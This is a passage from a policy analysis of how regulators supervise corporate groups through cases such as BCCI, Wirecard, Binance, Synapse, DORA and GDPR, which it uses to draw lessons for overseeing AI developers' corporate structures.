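The harm to innocent subsidiaries is harder to justify. To put a company on the Entity List, officials need specific facts that give them reasonable cause to suspect it. Under the Affiliates Rule, a subsidiary of that company would face the same restrictions solely because of who owns it. If a listed company bought half of a German maker of hospital scanners, the manufacturer could immediately lose access to American parts despite having done nothing wrong.

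The German scanner maker could ask to be excluded, and BIS expected about 35 such requests a year under the rule. But an exclusion changes the owner's entry on the list. The committee in charge, which includes the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, must agree to that unanimously, although it can add a company by majority vote. So the scanner maker would come under the restrictions without any vote, and a single department could block its exclusion. The EU's presumption against parent companies, which the Commission used against X, is fairer in this respect because a company can rebut it with evidence in court.

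BIS's best defence is that an owner with half the shares can usually get what it wants from a subsidiary, including goods the owner couldn't buy itself, and that outsiders would rarely notice. That is a good reason to suspect such subsidiaries by default, though it would be a better one if an innocent company could clear its name by a majority vote and within a fixed time.

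## BCCI, Wirecard and Binance: financial groups without a supervisor for the whole

Bank supervisors, unlike export officials, can refuse a bank a licence because its group's structure prevents them from seeing how it works. They don't have to prove that anyone has done anything wrong. European law spelled out this power after the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) closed in 1991.

The power supports consolidated supervision, which applies the accountants' idea of treating a group as one company. A single authority supervises the whole group, while local authorities watch the branches and subsidiaries in their own countries. Without that single authority, a group can make a weak bank look healthy by moving assets into it before an inspection. Some American owners of several banks used to do this, according to testimony in *The Regulators*, a chapter of a 1992 US Senate report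 on BCCI.

### BCCI: a head office that nobody supervised

The banker Agha Hasan Abedi founded BCCI in 1972. The branch figures below come from a parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard, *HC Deb 06 November 1992 vol 213 cc523-94*.

| Part of the group | Place of registration | What it did | Supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BCCI Holdings | Luxembourg | Owned the banks | Luxembourg |
| BCCI SA | Luxembourg | Ran 47 branches in 13 countries, including Britain | Luxembourg; the Bank of England licensed its deposit-taking in Britain |
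| BCCI Overseas | Cayman Islands | Ran 63 branches in 28 countries | The Cayman Islands, at least in name |
| Other subsidiaries and affiliates | Various countries | Ran 255 offices in 28 countries | Local authorities |
| Senior management | None, because it was not a separate company | Ran the group from London | Nobody, for the group as a whole |

Until 1987 two firms split the audit of BCCI, one covering the Luxembourg side and the other the Cayman side. Neither had a full view of dealings between the two banks.

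Each authority had a reason to leave supervision of the group to another. Luxembourg said that 98% of BCCI's activities were outside its jurisdiction, and it had no right to see the records in London. The Cayman Islands attracted banks by regulating them lightly. The Bank of England considered BCCI a foreign bank, and the Banking Act 1979 let it rely on a foreign supervisor's assurances about an institution whose principal place of business was abroad. It relied on such assurances from the country of registration when it licensed BCCI SA in June 1980, although BCCI SA's principal place of business was by then in Britain, according to the House of Lords' *Three Rivers District Council v. Bank of England* (2001).

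In 1985 Luxembourg suggested that BCCI set up a separate British company so that the Bank of England could become the lead supervisor. The Bank discouraged the idea. Brian Quinn, one of its directors, later explained to Parliament, "You become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate." If regulators follow that principle, groups that are hard to supervise are less likely to have a lead supervisor.

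The Bank's examiners spent a week at BCCI that December. One official wrote afterwards that BCCI's real head office occupied six floors of a building in Leadenhall Street, in London's financial district, and that the Bank was effectively its main supervisor. The official then proposed giving BCCI a better British licence if it moved its central staff out of Leadenhall Street.

Luxembourg next pressed for a college of supervisors, a committee of the authorities responsible for different parts of BCCI. Hong Kong's Commissioner of Banking (1991), who joined the college in July 1989, listed its first members as Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland. The commissioner dated its first meeting to July 1988, whereas *The Regulators* put it in April.

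The college could compare information, question BCCI's managers and auditors, and urge changes. But it couldn't give the group orders, and none of its members accepted responsibility for the whole. At the first meeting the supervisors discussed BCCI's very large loans to a few borrowers but didn't ask for a timetable for reducing them. Swaleh Naqvi, one of BCCI's top executives, objected to adding more countries and argued that the group needed a single supervisor. He was right about the need for a single supervisor, although *The Regulators* concluded that BCCI's real aim was to keep the Americans out. In spring 1989 the auditors, Price Waterhouse, told the college that some of the largest borrowers weren't even paying interest. Neither Luxembourg nor the Bank of England demanded a specific remedy.

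In April 1990 Price Waterhouse reported to the Bank that some transactions were "false and deceitful". The Bank let BCCI stay open because it hoped the government of Abu Dhabi, which had recently acquired 77% of the holding company, would rescue it. It also let BCCI move its headquarters and records to Abu Dhabi, where British and American investigators later couldn't get at the records.

Luxembourg used its strongest power in June 1990, when it gave BCCI 12 to 15 months to leave the country. The Cayman supervisor said that BCCI Overseas would then have to leave too. The group needed a new home, so the college began planning to replace it with three banks in London, Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong, each with its own supervisor. The three banks would have had the same majority owner, but the plan included no supervisor for all three together. The Bank of England abandoned the plan after Price Waterhouse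 reported widespread fraud in June 1991. On 5 July, authorities in several countries closed BCCI.

### What Bingham found

The British government asked a senior judge, Lord Justice Bingham, to examine how the authorities had supervised BCCI. The Bingham report, published in October 1992, concluded that the Bank of England had relied on Luxembourg for too long. It also found that the Bank had needed no new law to act, because even in 1979 the Bank was "not only entitled but obliged to refuse a licence" if a group's structure prevented it from finding out how the business was run. Bingham still supported making the power explicit, and considered the need to outlaw such structures the most important lesson of the affair.

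*The Regulators* was harsher, describing the Bank as inadvertently becoming a partner in a cover-up from April 1990. Bingham found no cover-up and no bad faith, according to Hansard's *HL Deb 22 October 1992 vol 539 cc859-74* (1992). He saw far more of the Bank's papers, but held the inquiry in private and couldn't force anyone to give evidence. When depositors sued the Bank, the House of Lords ruled that a court couldn't rely on Bingham's conclusions. The two accounts differ mainly about motives, and agree that no supervisor had taken charge of the whole group.

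In the United States, BCCI also hid what it owned. In 1981 the Federal Reserve allowed a group of Middle Eastern investors to buy a Washington bank, later called First American. The Federal Reserve suspected that BCCI was behind the purchase, but the investors and their lawyers gave assurances that BCCI was neither financing nor directing it. BCCI had secretly acquired the bank through these investors and had lent huge sums against the bank's shares. The Federal Reserve learned of those loans from Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, who was running a criminal investigation.

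New York's register of AI developers has a similar weakness. Each developer names its own owners, and a list of shareholders doesn't show who lent them the money for their shares. The small daily penalty for a false entry wouldn't deter anyone who was hiding an owner.

### The right to say no

The Basle Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the main industrial countries, now spells its name Basel. The Basle Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) set out four standards:

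- A capable home authority should supervise every international bank and banking group as a whole. It should receive figures for the worldwide business and check them. It should also be able to block company structures that hinder supervision and stop the group from opening in particular countries.
- A bank needs consent from both its home authority and the host country before it opens abroad. If a group in a third country owns the bank, that group's home authority must consent too.
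- Home authorities should have the right to collect information from the group's foreign offices.
- A host country that finds any of these standards unmet can impose restrictions or refuse entry.

The last standard gives the others some force, because a country can enforce it without waiting for an international body. A host may still admit a poorly supervised bank, but only if it agrees to supervise the local business by itself. Under the standards, if neither authority objects to the usual division of responsibilities, each has accepted its share, so neither can later claim it was waiting for the other.

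Under these standards, Britain would have had to ask whether Luxembourg had the "practical capability" to supervise BCCI as a whole, and Luxembourg itself would have said no. But the standards weren't law, and each country had to decide for itself whether another's supervisor was good enough. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law journal article, argued that the standards left gaps and did not significantly improve regulation. The Basle Committee's *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996) proposed ways around the obstacles supervisors had met in applying the standards.

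A 1991 American law had already barred new foreign banks that had no consolidated supervision at home. *The Regulators* pointed out that a bank could still enter if its home country supervised it badly.

An EU directive made refusal compulsory (European Parliament and Council, 1995). Authorities must refuse to license a bank, investment firm or insurer if its "close links" with other people or companies prevent effective supervision. They must also refuse if the law of a non-EU country that governs one of those people or companies prevents this, or if that law is too difficult to enforce.

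A close link exists when one person or company controls another, or holds at least 20% of its votes or capital. Two companies under the same permanent controller are also closely linked. Alder's 20% of Alder Compute would qualify, as would Microsoft's and the OpenAI Foundation's stakes in OpenAI Group. When there is a close link, the supervisor has to understand the relationship before it grants a licence, and the firm has to keep providing the information afterwards. The low threshold is reasonable because the link doesn't make anybody liable for a fine.

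The directive also requires a bank's head office to be in the same member state as its registered office. Under later British guidance, in the PRA Rulebook's *COND Threshold Conditions*, the head office is where the directors and senior managers make the main decisions, even if the firm does most of its business elsewhere. BCCI SA, registered in Luxembourg and managed from London, would not have met the directive's requirement.

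Bingham had also wanted a binding rule against choosing a country to escape stricter supervision elsewhere. The 1995 directive includes this only in its preamble, which explains the law but doesn't impose duties. It was still in the preamble when the EU replaced its banking directive (EUR-Lex, 2000). Only the head-office rule became binding, possibly because it is easier to locate a head office than to prove why a company chose a country.

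AI regulators don't have these powers. New York comes closest with its compulsory register, but section 1428 doesn't expressly let officials reject a complete and truthful statement on the grounds that the group behind it is too opaque. The EU's AI Office doesn't license providers in advance.

A head-office rule would be fairly easy to add to AI law and would probably stop Alder from presenting its small Dublin subsidiary as the provider of a model that its American board directs. Copying the Basel standards would be harder, because a host country can insist on a home supervisor only if one exists. The United States, where most of the largest developers are based, has no federal AI authority that supervises whole groups.

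Licensing delays would also do more harm in AI than in banking, because a developer's model may be obsolete after a year's wait, while a bank that waits a year for permission to open abroad loses some business. There is also a real risk that officials would treat structures such as Anthropic's trust as suspicious merely because they are unusual. The close-links rule limits this risk because its test is whether a structure prevents supervision, not whether it is complicated.

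### Wirecard: the parent as a technology company

The post-BCCI rules depend on someone recognising that a group is financial. Wirecard AG, a German payments company, owned a bank, so it might have come under consolidated supervision as a financial holding company. EU rules at the time defined this as a parent whose subsidiaries were exclusively or mainly banks and other financial institutions. The German regulator, BaFin, classed Wirecard AG as a technology company. BaFin therefore supervised Wirecard Bank but had no banking supervision powers over the parent or most of the other subsidiaries.

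This reading had some basis. Wirecard processed card payments for shops and websites, which involves a lot of software, and much of its reported profit came from outside its bank. But some of that reported business was false. If a regulator classifies a group by the mix of business in its accounts, invented sales outside the bank make the group look less like a bank.

In June 2020 Wirecard's auditor, EY, refused to approve the 2019 accounts because it couldn't confirm €1.9 billion that was supposed to be in trustee accounts in the Philippines. Wirecard then admitted that the money probably didn't exist, and filed for insolvency on 25 June. A bank supervisor for the whole group could have demanded proof of those balances earlier. It might not have done so, since the BCCI college waited even after auditors gave it detailed warnings, but BaFin's classification of Wirecard gave BaFin fewer chances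 to ask.

BaFin had another way to scrutinize the parent company, because Wirecard's shares traded on the German stock market. At the time, BaFin and a private panel shared responsibility for checking listed companies' accounts. The panel examined them first, and BaFin could take over only in limited circumstances, such as when a company refused to cooperate. BaFin asked the panel to examine Wirecard in early 2019, but the panel had a small staff and no power to investigate crimes.

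The European Securities and Markets Authority reviewed this arrangement in November 2020. It found that the panel hadn't properly examined the parts of Wirecard's accounts that press reports had questioned, and that BaFin and the panel had different ideas about who should handle suspected fraud. Secrecy rules also kept them from sharing information. The agency also criticised BaFin's independence, partly because BaFin reported to the finance ministry so often and in such detail. The review concerned accounts, so it didn't settle whether BaFin should have classed the parent as a financial holding company.

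A 2021 German law let BaFin examine a listed company's accounts itself from the start, and search premises with a court's permission. The panel lost its role at the end of that year. BaFin can now demand documents from a company like Wirecard AG without first deciding whether it is a bank or a technology company.

AI laws mostly avoid that classification. Under the American state laws, a car maker that trains a large enough model is a frontier developer, whatever its main business. But the laws' tests rely on the company's own figures for computing and revenue, so a developer that understated either could escape the rules, or the heavier ones. AI regulators can ask for these figures when they suspect something, but none has a routine power like BaFin's to inspect the accounts of every company that might be covered.

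New York could also get stuck at a subsidiary, as BaFin did, if it recognised Alder Training as a developer but not Alder Inc.

### Binance: no headquarters and no named company

Binance is the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. BCCI had a head office that supervisors overlooked, but Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, claimed in 2020 that his company had no headquarters and that its office was wherever he happened to be. Customers worldwide used one website, binance.com, which didn't clearly belong to any regulated company.

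Binance gained a regulated British subsidiary by buying a firm that already had a licence. In May 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, approved Binance's purchase of a small investment firm called EddieUK, which became Binance Markets Limited. A year later the subsidiary hadn't done any regulated business. During that year the FCA noticed that binance.com seemed to be offering British customers risky products, including cryptocurrency-based products of a kind the FCA had banned for ordinary investors.

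The FCA sent the subsidiary two formal demands for information in April and May 2021. According to its *First Supervisory Notice* (2021), the FCA asked for the trading names and functions of every company in the group, the legal entity behind binance.com, and the companies that a British customer would have a contract with. The subsidiary replied to the first demand that questions about the wider group weren't appropriate or relevant to its own application. The subsidiary still didn't name the company behind the website in its second reply.

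On 25 June 2021 the FCA concluded that Binance's subsidiary was "not capable of being effectively supervised". It didn't have to prove that Binance had cheated anyone. The notice cited the group's complicated structure and wide geographical spread, which appeared to be delaying reliable information. Those factors come from the paragraph of British guidance that implemented the post-BCCI rule on close links.

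The FCA barred the subsidiary from regulated business without FCA consent, made it keep records about British customers in Britain and required a prominent notice on binance.com. The FCA's *Consumer warning on Binance Markets Limited and the Binance Group* (2021) reports that the subsidiary complied fully. But it had not been doing any regulated business, so the ban only stopped it from starting. According to the notice, customers' arrangements with binance.com hadn't changed. Refusing a licence works well against a group that needs one, such as a bank, but much less well against a website already serving customers from abroad.

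The United States relied instead on where Binance's customers were. Its anti-money-laundering rules cover a money-transmitting business anywhere in the world if it does a substantial part of its business in the country, so prosecutors didn't need to find a headquarters. In November 2023 Binance Holdings Limited, a Cayman Islands company, pleaded guilty to breaking those rules and American sanctions. It agreed to pay about $4.3 billion and accept an outside monitor with access to its records. Zhao also pleaded guilty and resigned as chief executive. The monitor gave the authorities much of what the FCA had been refused, but only after years of investigation and under threat of a trial.

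In December 2025 the regulator of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone, licensed three separate Binance companies to run the international platform. One is an exchange, one handles clearing and custody (completing agreed trades and holding customers' assets), and one is a broker. The companies are divided by job and share one regulator, whereas the plan for BCCI's three banks divided the business by country and gave each bank a different supervisor. A customer or foreign authority can now find out which Binance company does what. But the licences don't by themselves put every other Binance company under the same supervisor, or show where the group's senior managers make their decisions.

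The AI Office would be better placed than the FCA to deal with similar refusals, because it can fine a provider that withholds information and order it to withdraw the model, not just suspend a local subsidiary. But it can demand information only from a provider it has identified, and the FCA's trouble began because nobody would name the company behind the service. New York's office could avoid some of that trouble by using its registration form to ask for a list of every company in the group and what each one does, which was the FCA's first question.

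## Synapse and the EU's DORA: supervising the vendors behind a bank

Synapse Financial Technologies, an American software company, went bankrupt in April 2024. Unlike in the Binance case, everybody could name the companies involved, but those companies couldn't agree on how much of the customers' money each should have been holding.

### An app, a middleware company and four banks

Synapse sold middleware, software that connected financial apps to banks. The apps, about 100 of them according to the payments news site PYMNTS, weren't banks and needed one to hold their customers' money. The banks were Evolve Bank & Trust, AMG National Trust Bank, Lineage Bank and American Bank.

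At first Synapse worked with a single bank. In 2023 it started a cash management programme, which placed a subsidiary, Synapse Brokerage, between the apps and several banks. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, described the result in its lawsuit against Synapse, *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025).

Suppose a customer's app had joined the programme and her employer paid her $2,000. The money arrived at Evolve. Synapse moved it to Synapse Brokerage, which pooled it with other customers' money in an account it held in its own name at AMG. If she then paid her rent by bank transfer, Lineage sent the payment on Synapse's instructions, and if she used her debit card, Evolve processed it. Synapse had to keep moving money between the banks to cover these payments.

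According to the CFPB, Synapse was responsible for tracking each customer's money and making its records match the banks'. But the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) wrote in *Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts* (2024) that the apps kept the ledgers of their customers' balances. Both could be partly right, since the apps needed to show customers their balances and Synapse needed to know which bank held the money. Still, it is a bad sign that two federal regulators described the main ledger differently after the system had failed.

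Many customers thought the government insured their money because the apps had advertised it as FDIC-insured. The FDIC covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank for each type of ownership. It can also cover people whose money is in a pooled account if reliable records show who owns what. Synapse marketed its programme as a way to get more of this insurance by spreading money across banks, so a customer with money at four banks could in principle insure $1 million.

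But the FDIC pays only when a bank fails, and none of these banks did. Even accurate advertising could therefore mislead customers, because the insurance didn't cover a failure at Synapse or at the app.

### The freeze and the missing money

Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024 and hoped to sell its business to TabaPay for $9.7 million. TabaPay insisted that Synapse and Evolve first settle a dispute about missing money and make sure the accounts at Evolve were fully funded. They couldn't, and the sale collapsed.

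On 11 May Evolve lost access to the online dashboard that showed customers' balances, and Synapse stopped sending its daily ledger reports. Evolve and Lineage both froze the customer accounts they held. Customers couldn't use their cards, pay bills or receive wages.

The court appointed a trustee, Jelena McWilliams, on 24 May. Synapse dismissed its last employees the same day, according to Banking Dive. Court filings cited by the FDIC show that McWilliams then struggled to access Synapse's data, partly because employees with the necessary logins had left.

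Banking Dive reported that about 85,000 customers of one app, Yotta, were locked out in late May. The total for all the apps must have been higher. The trustee's August report, published by the law firm Cravath (2024), shows that on 24 May the four banks held $219.0 million in pooled accounts:

- AMG held $110.3 million.
- Lineage held $61.8 million.
- Evolve held $46.9 million.
- American Bank held $43,339.

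Synapse's records showed that customers should have had more, and the trustee estimated the shortfall at $60–90 million. By January 2025 the banks had returned more than $192 million to customers, according to the trustee's report in Cravath (2025), but some people had waited over eight months. American Banker's *CFPB to refund $46 million to Synapse victims* reported that the banks had paid what they believed they owed.

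Synapse itself had little left to pay with, and in September 2025 a court approved a settlement in which it accepted a civil penalty of $1. The CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc* explains that this penalty let the agency compensate the victims from a fund of penalties collected in its other cases. The CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund* page records an allocation of $46,248,291 on 28 November 2025, which is between 51% and 77% of the estimated shortfall. The amount may partly reflect what was available, since the CFPB (2026) reported that the fund had only $47.3 million at the end of September.

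Authorities have also opened other cases. Crowdfund Insider's *CFPB Allocates $46M to Victims of Synapse Fintech Collapse* mentioned a criminal investigation and an inquiry into former executives. In June 2026 Lineage agreed to an FDIC order without admitting wrongdoing. But the terms listed in PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (2026) concern the bank's capital, bad loans and funding, not its records of Synapse's customers.

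### How each company could blame another

| Company | Its job | Whom it could blame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An app | Dealt with customers and showed them a balance | Synapse, which moved the money, or the banks, which held it |
| Synapse | Directed and tracked the money | Evolve, for holding less than Synapse's records showed |
| Evolve | Held some customers' money; processed cards and incoming payments for others | Synapse, which had moved many customers' money to other banks |
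| AMG | Held pooled deposits | Synapse Brokerage, the account holder |
| Lineage | Sent customers' payments | Synapse, whose instructions it followed |

Each of these answers could be true of one part of the chain. To test them, an investigator needed records from every bank, and Synapse was supposed to match those records. The settlement with Synapse doesn't show where the missing money went, or even how much of it existed. If Synapse had recorded some deposits twice, for example, part of the shortfall would be an error in its ledger.

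Evolve and Synapse knew by September 2023 at the latest that Evolve's holdings were tens of millions of dollars short. They publicly blamed each other, but the accounts stayed open for another eight months. Customers could not have discovered the problem, because the balance on their screens looked normal.

The FDIC generally holds that a bank remains responsible for its deposit business when it hires another company to do part of it. This rule is sensible for a bank with one vendor, but in Synapse's case, each bank could answer for the deposits in its own records while the banks' combined deposits still fell short of what customers were owed.

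### Making banks keep the records

In September 2024 the FDIC's board voted unanimously to propose that banks keep their own records of who owns the money in such pooled accounts. The proposal calls these customers "beneficial owners", but it means the owners of the money, not of a company. A bank would have to:

- record each customer's identity, balance and type of ownership in a standard electronic format;
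- reconcile the accounts every day;
- have an executive certify each year that the bank had set up and tested the system.

A bank could still pay a vendor to keep the records. But the bank would need direct and continuous access to them, even if the vendor went bankrupt, and someone independent of the vendor would have to check them periodically.

Daily reconciliation would probably not have prevented the original errors, but it would have shown a mismatch within days. Travis Hill, then the FDIC's vice chairman, also thought better bank records would have exposed the problem much sooner, according to American Banker's *FDIC proposes new custodial deposit rule, finalizes merger policy*.

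Hill nevertheless doubted that the FDIC had the legal authority for the rule, the ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported. The FDIC based the proposal on its duty to pay insurance quickly when a bank fails. That need is real, because the FDIC couldn't have paid Synapse's customers quickly if one of the banks had failed too. But much of the rule's benefit would come when no bank had failed, which is less closely related to that duty.

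The proposal seems to have stalled. The FDIC withdrew three other proposals in March 2025 but left this one pending, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Administration Outlook* (2025). KPMG's selection of planned rules in *Regulatory Agendas* (2026) doesn't include it. Hill is now the FDIC's chairman.

### The EU's register of technology contracts

The EU requires financial firms to keep records of their vendors as well as their customers. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), adopted in 2022 and applied since January 2025, is meant to keep banks, insurers, investment firms and crypto-asset companies working through cyberattacks and computer failures.

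Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for information and communications technology (ICT), which includes cloud computing, software and data services. The register identifies the supplier, its ultimate parent and the service, and shows which of the firm's activities depend on that service. If the service supports a critical or important activity, the register must also list the subcontractors it depends on, in order of their place in the supply chain.

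Suppose a bank buys an AI assistant that a software company built on Alder's model and runs through a cloud company. If the assistant helps to approve payments, the register should list the software company, the cloud company and Alder. If it only drafts marketing emails, the register may list only the software company. A register like this would have been very useful to a Pentagon contractor looking for hidden uses of Claude, although it could have missed the less important ones.

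DORA also requires contracts to guarantee that a firm can recover its data if a supplier becomes insolvent. Such a clause would have helped Evolve only if somebody at Synapse could still carry it out. A bank that already has its own copy of the data doesn't need a former employee's login to get it.

### What a legal entity identifier reveals

The register identifies most suppliers by a legal entity identifier (LEI), a code of 20 letters and digits that belongs to one legal entity. Firms can instead identify a European supplier by its number in the EU's linked business registers. This saves small suppliers the cost of an LEI, but it makes the firms' registers harder to combine, since two banks may use different codes for the same company.

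Governments created the LEI system after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Lehman consisted of thousands of legal entities, and its trading partners had recorded them under different names, abbreviations and internal codes, so firms and regulators couldn't quickly work out how much each entity owed and to whom. Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, backed a worldwide identifier, and a foundation in Switzerland now manages the system.

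Anyone can look up an LEI and find the company's official name, address and registration number. The record should also list the company's direct and ultimate parents, but only if they consolidate it in their accounts. It needn't list a minority shareholder, a person who controls the company, or a foundation that appoints its board without consolidating it.

An LEI for Alder Compute, for instance, might lead to the outside fund rather than to Alder if the fund includes Alder Compute in its consolidated accounts. At X, a chain of LEIs could have led from the Dublin company up to X.AI Holdings but not to Elon Musk, because a private individual doesn't publish consolidated accounts. Companies also supply much of this information themselves, and some don't renew it every year as required.

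LEIs help prevent confusion between two similarly named companies, but they can't show which one has the engineers, the money or the power to decide. They would have added little at Synapse, because the companies' identities were already clear and the uncertainty was about balances.

### Choosing the critical suppliers

Three EU authorities, one each for banking, insurance and securities markets, use the registers to find suppliers on which too much of the financial system depends. They judge each supplier by four criteria:

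- how much a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services;
- how important the financial firms that rely on it are;
- how far those firms depend on it for critical or important activities, including through subcontractors;
- how hard it would be to replace.

If the supplier belongs to a group, the authorities assess the services of the whole group, so a cloud company can't avoid designation by dividing its contracts among subsidiaries. A designated group must then name one legal entity as the authorities' point of contact.

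On 18 November 2025 the authorities published their first list, which has 19 suppliers (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (TLT, *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*), as well as Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP (PayTechLaw, *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*). The other suppliers include data-centre operators and companies that make technology for financial firms.

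The list has no specialist AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models and sell other developers' models through their clouds, so the overseers can ask how using those models affects banks' resilience. An AI developer could join the list without selling directly to a bank, because indirect dependence counts. Enough banks would have to use its models for critical work and record it in their registers.

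Each supplier has one of the three authorities as its lead overseer. The overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, for example to security or to the use of subcontractors. A supplier has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain why it won't.

If a supplier withholds information or blocks an inspection, the lead overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. A supplier with annual turnover of €36.5 billion averages €100 million a day, so it could owe up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total. That total is about 0.5% of its annual turnover, compared with maximum fines of 3% for providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act and 6% under the Digital Services Act. Like the AI Act, DORA has no explicit rule on whether a parent's turnover counts if the designated supplier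 is a subsidiary.

The penalty doesn't apply to a supplier that answers every question and then rejects the advice. In that case, national supervisors can warn the banks that use the supplier and, as a last resort, order them to suspend or end their use of the service.

The first full year of oversight was 2026. Lead overseers normally have to publish any penalties, and none seems to have become public so far. EU financial firms may use a designated supplier based outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation. The first such deadline was 18 November 2026.

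### Britain's first four designations

Britain took longer to name its critical suppliers. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had been watching the risk since 2017 and warned in 2021 that reliance on a few cloud companies could threaten financial stability, according to HM Treasury (2024). Parliament created the legal powers in 2023, and the detailed rules took effect in January 2025. But according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026), the rules bind a supplier only after the Treasury, the finance ministry, has designated it, so they applied to no supplier until July 2026.

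Designation takes around six months and usually starts with a recommendation from a financial regulator, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*.

| | EU | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who designates suppliers? | The three financial authorities | The Treasury |
| First list | 19 suppliers, November 2025 | Four suppliers, July 2026 |
| Who oversees them? | One lead overseer for each supplier | The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA, jointly |
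| What can the overseers do? | Demand information, inspect and recommend changes; impose penalties for obstruction | Make binding rules, give orders, censure a supplier publicly and restrict its services to financial firms |
| Must a foreign supplier have a local subsidiary? | Yes | No |

The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) named the first four companies. Oracle Corporation UK Limited is British, Google Cloud EMEA Limited and Microsoft Ireland Operations Ltd are Irish, and Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL is from Luxembourg. The Treasury chose these European subsidiaries rather than the American parents that develop the technology. The announcement gives the companies' exact legal names, whereas the list of companies that signed the EU's AI code of practice uses trade names.

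None of the four is a specialist AI developer. Earlier in 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of members of Parliament, urged the government to designate both AI and cloud providers, according to Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). The Treasury has so far designated cloud providers but not AI providers, although Lewis Silkin expects more designations (*UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*, 2026).

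### Can a local subsidiary fix anything?

A supplier's EU subsidiary may give a regulator an address but little power over the service. If a faulty update from Seattle stops payments in Frankfurt, the people who can reverse it are probably in Seattle. DORA doesn't require the subsidiary to own the data centres, employ the engineers or approve updates, and the supplier can still run its services from anywhere in the world. A small office with a director and a lawyer might satisfy the duty to have a subsidiary, which is less strict than the EU's head-office rule for banks.

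A lead overseer can inspect premises outside the EU as well as the subsidiary, because DORA's drafters expected some suppliers to keep their important staff and machines abroad. But the supplier has to consent, and the host country's authorities must not object. A large supplier will normally agree, since it wants to keep its European customers. A foreign government's objection is harder to overcome, because the supplier can't waive it.

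The EU also has leverage through the banks. If supervisors can forbid European banks to buy from the company, no European court has to enforce an order in Seattle. Hadfield's proposal for a register of AI models relies on buyers in the same way.

This leverage is limited, since the authorities designate a supplier partly because banks would find it hard to replace. If supervisors ordered hundreds of banks to leave Amazon's cloud within a month, they could cause the kind of disruption DORA is supposed to prevent, and Amazon would know this. The threat is more believable when it applies to one service or only to new contracts, or when it gives banks a year or two to move.

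On balance the subsidiary is worth having, mainly for routine oversight, such as delivering documents, arranging inspections and getting answers in working hours. It offers more than the representative that a foreign AI provider must appoint under the AI Act, because it belongs to the supplier's own group and the supplier can't simply end its mandate. In an emergency, though, it may be able to do little more than pass an order on to Seattle. It would be much more useful then if the law also required that someone at the subsidiary have the authority to order a faulty update reversed, and that the supplier test this regularly.

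## Data protection: Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Clearview

DORA requires a critical foreign supplier to open an EU subsidiary, but the subsidiary doesn't have to make any decisions. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), doesn't require foreign companies to open an EU office, but a company whose EU office makes the decisions about personal data can deal mainly with one regulator instead of one in every member state.

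### Controllers, processors and lead regulators

The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, the person or company that decides why and how to use personal data. Joint controllers make those decisions together. A processor handles the data on a controller's instructions, as a cloud company usually does for its customers.

These roles depend on the use of the data, so one company can have more than one. The cloud company in the Alder example is a processor when it stores prompts only because Alder asks it to, and a controller when it studies them to improve its own products. Users can have duties too. The Garante (2026), Italy's data protection authority, reported that it had warned users of platforms such as Grok and ChatGPT about making fake images and voices of other people.

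A company can be the controller of personal data it never holds. OpenAI hired Yoti to check the ages of ChatGPT users in Italy. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), Yoti collected users' selfies or identity documents and sent OpenAI only a session number and the result. OpenAI was still the controller, and Yoti its processor, because OpenAI had decided to check ages and chosen the method.

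Each national regulator normally enforces the GDPR in its own country. But if a controller has a main establishment in the EU (roughly, the office that makes the decisions about personal data), or only one establishment there, the regulator in that country becomes the lead regulator for any use of data that affects several countries. The lead regulator consults the others, which can object to its draft decisions, but the controller deals with a single regulator. Other regulators can still handle purely local cases and take urgent temporary measures.

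### Google: subsidiaries in Spain and Ireland

A European subsidiary can bring its foreign parent under EU law even if the subsidiary makes no decisions. In *Google Spain* (2014), decided under an older privacy law, a man wanted Google to stop showing links to old newspaper notices about his debts. Google Inc. ran the search engine from California, while its Spanish subsidiary only sold advertising.

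Nobody disputed that Google Spain did real and lasting business in Spain, according to the text of the judgment on CYRILLA, a legal database. That made it an "establishment" of its parent. According to the lawyers Cooper, Young and van Quathem, Google Spain handled no personal data for the search results, but the advertising it sold was so closely linked to the search engine that Spanish law applied to Google Inc. The EU's Court of Justice thus used the subsidiary to decide which law applied and placed the duty to remove links on the parent, which could remove them.

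In January 2019 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google LLC, the American company formerly called Google Inc., €50 million. It found that people setting up Android phones got no clear explanation of how Google would use their data, and that Google hadn't obtained valid consent for personalised advertising. Google challenged the fine before the Conseil d'État (2020), France's highest administrative court, arguing that its main establishment was in Ireland and that only the Irish regulator could act.

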